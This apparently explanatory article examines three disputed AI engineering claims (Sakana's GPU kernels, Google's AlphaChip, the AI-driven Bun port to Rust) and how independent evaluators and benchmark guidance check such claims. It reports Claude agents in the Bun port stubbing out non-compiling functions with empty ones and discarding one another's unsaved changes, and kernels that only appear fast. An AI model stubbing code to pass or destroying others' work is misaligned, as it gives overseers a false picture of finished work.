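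A reader can sometimes spot a false speed-up without running anything, by working out the fastest time the hardware allows. Suppose a kernel adds two lists, each containing a billion four-byte numbers. It has to read 8 gigabytes and write 4. A GPU that moves 3,000 gigabytes a second needs at least 4 milliseconds for this, so a reported time of 0.1 milliseconds means the kernel didn't do the work or the timer was wrong.

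Even a real speed-up can come from comparing a kernel with an inefficient program. One of Sakana's largest claimed gains was for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, a square table of numbers that are all zero except along one diagonal. The general method for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 4,096³ multiplications. If one matrix is diagonal, a programmer can get the same answer by multiplying each row of the other by a single number, which takes only 4,096². If the original program uses the general method, a kernel that uses the simpler one does 4,096 times fewer multiplications. But any competent programmer who noticed the diagonal could do the same in ordinary PyTorch, so the gain wouldn't show unusual skill at writing kernels.

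Sakana said that it had tightened the test and was revising its results. The remaining evidence suggests that the system could write some working kernels, but it doesn't support the advertised speed-ups. It also doesn't show that AI can't write fast kernels. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the flaw and still expected at least one widely used kernel to come from AI-driven optimization by the end of 2025.

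### Google's chip-placement method

The dispute over Google's chip-placement method has lasted much longer, partly because outsiders can't get the most important artifacts. A modern chip contains macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, and up to millions of smaller parts called standard cells. Their positions determine how much wire the chip needs, which affects its speed and power use.

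In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program could place the macros in under six hours, with layouts that matched or beat human designers' layouts on all key measures. The program uses reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error to raise a score. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

A company can show that the method produces usable layouts by manufacturing chips with them, but this doesn't show that the method beats people and conventional software. Showing that requires comparing finished layouts of the same chip.

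Nearly everyone who has measured the method has a stake in the result. The *Nature* team worked with Google, which makes chips with the method. Andrew Kahng, the senior author of the main replication, also helped develop RePlAce, a program that the method outperformed, according to the *Nature* paper. The critic Igor Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and helped write one of the two studies on which his critique relies. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report both of Markov's connections in *That Chip Has Sailed* and complain that his critique disclosed neither. These interests don't show which layouts are better, so a reader has to judge that from the experiments.

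Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tried to replicate the method with the code Google had released. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined their results with those of the study he had helped write inside Google. He concluded that the method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Simulated annealing also accepts some changes for the worse, less often as it goes on, to avoid getting stuck early. Markov published a later version in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

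Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng's team hadn't run the method as *Nature* described it. Cheng's team then repeated the work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. The table lists the main objections beside the changes.

| Objection to the 2023 test | Change in the new test |
|---|---|
| The program had no practice on earlier chips | It started from a model that Google had trained on 20 of its own chip blocks and released in August 2024 |
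| It had 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16 | It had 256 processes and still 8 GPUs, the set-up with the best results in a later Google paper |
| Training stopped too early | Training ran for twice the suggested number of rounds |
| The test chips used old 45- and 12-nanometre technology | The team added 7-nanometre designs |

The most serious objection was that the method had been tested without practice. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo by a version that has never seen a game of Go. The new test largely resolves this objection.

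The new results were still unfavourable to Google. The table shows them for BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, in 45-nanometre technology. The timing shortfall is the total lateness across all points where signals miss their deadline, so lower is better. Computing time counts one GPU as ten ordinary processors.

| Method | Wire (metres) | Power (watts) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Computing time (processor-hours) |
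|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, with practice | 33.2 | 4.57 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4.51 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce (2024 version) | 26.9 | 4.49 | 868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 23.1 | 4.43 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 4.47 | 322 | – |

AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing time as simulated annealing and produced a layout with more wire. The layout's timing was much better than annealing's, but human experts and the commercial program beat AlphaChip on every measure in the table. The experts took less than 12 hours for each design.

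Annealing needed less wire than AlphaChip in seven of nine combinations of chip and technology, while AlphaChip had the smaller timing shortfall in roughly half. Cheng and colleagues count the human layouts as better in five of the six cases with larger chips. They also enlarged Google's public test chip to 532 macros, because Google had said it uses the method on blocks with more than 500. Annealing again produced the better layout, in about 10 hours compared with 189 for AlphaChip.

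AlphaChip may do worse on finished chips because it learns from an estimate. Calculating a layout's real timing and power takes too long to do after every trial, so the program minimizes a cheaper score:

score = wire length + ½ density + ½ congestion

The three terms are scaled estimates of how much wire the layout needs, how tightly it packs its parts and how crowded its wiring will be. Cheng and colleagues took 30 good layouts of one chip and compared this score with the finished results. Their rank correlations imply that the layout with the better score had less wire in about 70 percent of pairs, but the smaller timing shortfall in only about 55 percent, where chance would give 50 percent. Goldie and colleagues reply that machine learning often succeeds with weakly correlated scores, citing language models that learn by guessing the next word. That is a fair reason not to reject the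 method on principle, but it also makes comparisons of finished chips more important.

Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is that its engineers used 10 of the system's layouts in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Goldie and colleagues argue, reasonably, that Google wouldn't risk a multibillion-dollar chip project to support a research paper. But the engineers' choice of a layout shows only that it was the best they had for that block, and an outsider can't tell how good the alternatives were.

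Google also ran a blind comparison in 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks without knowing who or what had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another program, it won 15, lost 1 and tied 4. Two equally good methods would produce a split as uneven as 13 to 4 only about 5 percent of the time, and 15 to 1 almost never. AlphaChip also ranked first more often than the human experts did. The comparison was well designed, but Google chose the blocks and keeps them secret, and the vendors' licences prohibit publishing the comparison in detail.

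Each side has accused the other of withholding data. Goldie and colleagues say they asked Cheng's team more than ten times for files they needed to repeat the 2023 tests. Cheng and colleagues say all their data are now public, while Google's data and code are still incomplete. When the magazine Communications of the ACM asked Google for AlphaChip's benchmark results, Google didn't provide them. Patrick Madden, who has studied chip-placement benchmarks for more than 20 years, had told the magazine for an earlier article that researchers can keep a method secret and still show what it does on public test chips.

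*Nature* opened an investigation in 2023. According to Goldie and colleagues, it ended in their favour, and the journal published an addendum in September 2024 instead of a correction. That supports the paper's account of what its authors did, but an editorial review doesn't replicate the results. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction in a journal or at a conference, although a separate team at Google did reproduce the results.

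The results may conflict because AlphaChip does better on Google's newest chips, with Google's settings and more training, than on any public test, or because Google compared it with weaker alternatives than those Cheng's team used. Google could settle much of this by releasing a few old chip blocks, with the competing layouts, for an outside laboratory to measure. Until then, the evidence supports the claim that AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough for real chips, but not that it generally beats human experts or the best conventional software.

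### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Outsiders can check much more of a recent claim about programming, because the program involved, Bun, and its tests are public. Bun runs JavaScript, the main language of websites, outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. If they forget, the program wastes memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

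In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the translation took 11 days and passed all of Bun's existing tests. He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he works for Anthropic. Anthropic benefits if people believe him, because it sells Claude and because Claude Code runs on Bun.

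| Part of the claim | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The Rust version passes the tests | Yes, by building the public code and running them |
| Nobody deleted or skipped tests to get this result | Yes, by comparing the test files before and after |
| The work took 11 days | Partly, because the saved changes have dates but don't record work done elsewhere |
| One engineer supervised it | No |
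| The model's work cost about $165,000 | No |
| Three engineers would have needed about a year | No, because nobody did the port by hand |

The tests are unusually good evidence. On one version of Linux there are 60,624 of them, with nearly 1.4 million separate checks. They existed before the port, and because they are written in TypeScript and test what Bun does, they work on both the Zig and Rust versions. But the agents could rerun them until everything passed, as NVIDIA's chip-design agent did with its tests, so a perfect result reveals little about faults the tests don't cover.

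Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and says his team has fixed them all. One came from code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Bun's Zig code did necessary work inside an assertion, which is a check that something is true. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the finished program, so the work never happened. In another case, the agents left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed.

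Human help explains part of the success. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. He then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once, with two others reviewing each piece of work. Early on, some copies disrupted one another by running commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. When functions wouldn't compile, other copies replaced them with empty ones. Sumner noticed both problems and changed the instructions.

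Memorization is a less likely explanation because, although Bun's Zig code was public, there was no Rust version for the model to have learned. The existing code gave the agents an exact description of what to write, which they wouldn't have for a new product. Selection is harder to rule out, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how many similar projects failed.

The comparison with human engineers is the weakest part of the claim. Sumner's estimate is about 100 times the engineering time of one person working for 11 days. He knows the program better than anyone, and rewrites by hand tend to overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months can take two years because the old program keeps gaining features that the team must add to the new one.

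But the 11 days end when the tests passed, before the software was ready for release. Sumner's team then did 11 rounds of security review and fixed the faults they found. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the Rust version had not appeared in a regular release by 19 July, 77 days after the work began. Nobody has published the actual hours, but if three engineers had worked on it for all 77 days, the saving would be about fivefold instead of a hundredfold.

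Everyday use tests software on new tasks. Willison searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun, which confirms that Anthropic had shipped the new version to its customers. Sumner reports that few of them noticed the change. He also says that the new version fixes 128 bugs. One bug wasted about 3 megabytes of memory each time Bun packaged a project. After 2,000 repetitions, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes and the new version was using 609. Sumner published the short script for this test, so others can try it on their own projects.

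Sumner's account therefore supports the conclusion that an expert who knew the program well used AI to translate a very large codebase with an excellent test suite, and that the result was good enough to ship in a widely used product. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model could have designed Bun, or that the same method would work on a program with few tests.

### Who checks claims independently

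A reader on social media, a university team and a blogger did most of the checking in these three cases. Organisations that specialise in evaluating AI models did none of it. They concentrate on the leading models' general abilities and on dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, so they rarely examine a claim about one engineering product.

| Organisation | What it checks | Main limit on its independence or access |
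|---|---|---|
| METR, a non-profit | How well agents complete long tasks, and whether they break the rules | Developers decide what access it gets before release and may review what it publishes |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Dangerous abilities and safeguards, often before release | Early access is voluntary, and it withholds some results for security reasons |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Risks to national security, and how US and foreign models compare | Early access is voluntary, and its government wants US companies to lead |
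| Epoch AI | Benchmark scores and long-term trends | It mostly tests released models, and some of its funding has come from a developer |

Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark shows why funding matters. OpenAI paid for the original set of problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, but Epoch didn't disclose this until December 2024, after it had announced the benchmark. Outsiders therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that it hadn't trained its models on the problems, though the arrangement doesn't prove that it did.

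An evaluator who can only send questions to a model can measure what it does, but can't check whether its training data contained the test's solutions. The developer may also change the model or its safeguards between the test and the release. CAISI avoided some of these problems when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, because it could download them and run them on its own computers. Most leading American models can't be downloaded.

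### Guidance on testing and reporting

Evaluators and readers can also use published guidance to look for faults in a test. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, covers two main kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the work if and only if the agent has completed the task. A third part covers what the test's makers should disclose, including known faults.

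Zhu and colleagues applied it to well-known benchmarks and found serious errors. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent that did nothing would have scored 38 percent, because some requests were impossible and the right response was to change nothing. They also estimated that KernelBench, the set of GPU tasks Sakana used, overstated how often agents wrote correct kernels by 31 percentage points, because it tested them on too few kinds of input. This fault could mislead a developer even if no kernel tampered with the test.

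In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which explains how to choose a benchmark that suits the evaluator's purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. A second NIST document, published in February, covers statistics. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its likely accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Buyers usually need the second figure, which is more uncertain.

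This guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns benchmarks. It would have helped Sakana find the flaw in its test program before the announcement. It would have done much less to settle the argument over AlphaChip, because a developer can follow every reporting recommendation and still keep its chip layouts secret.
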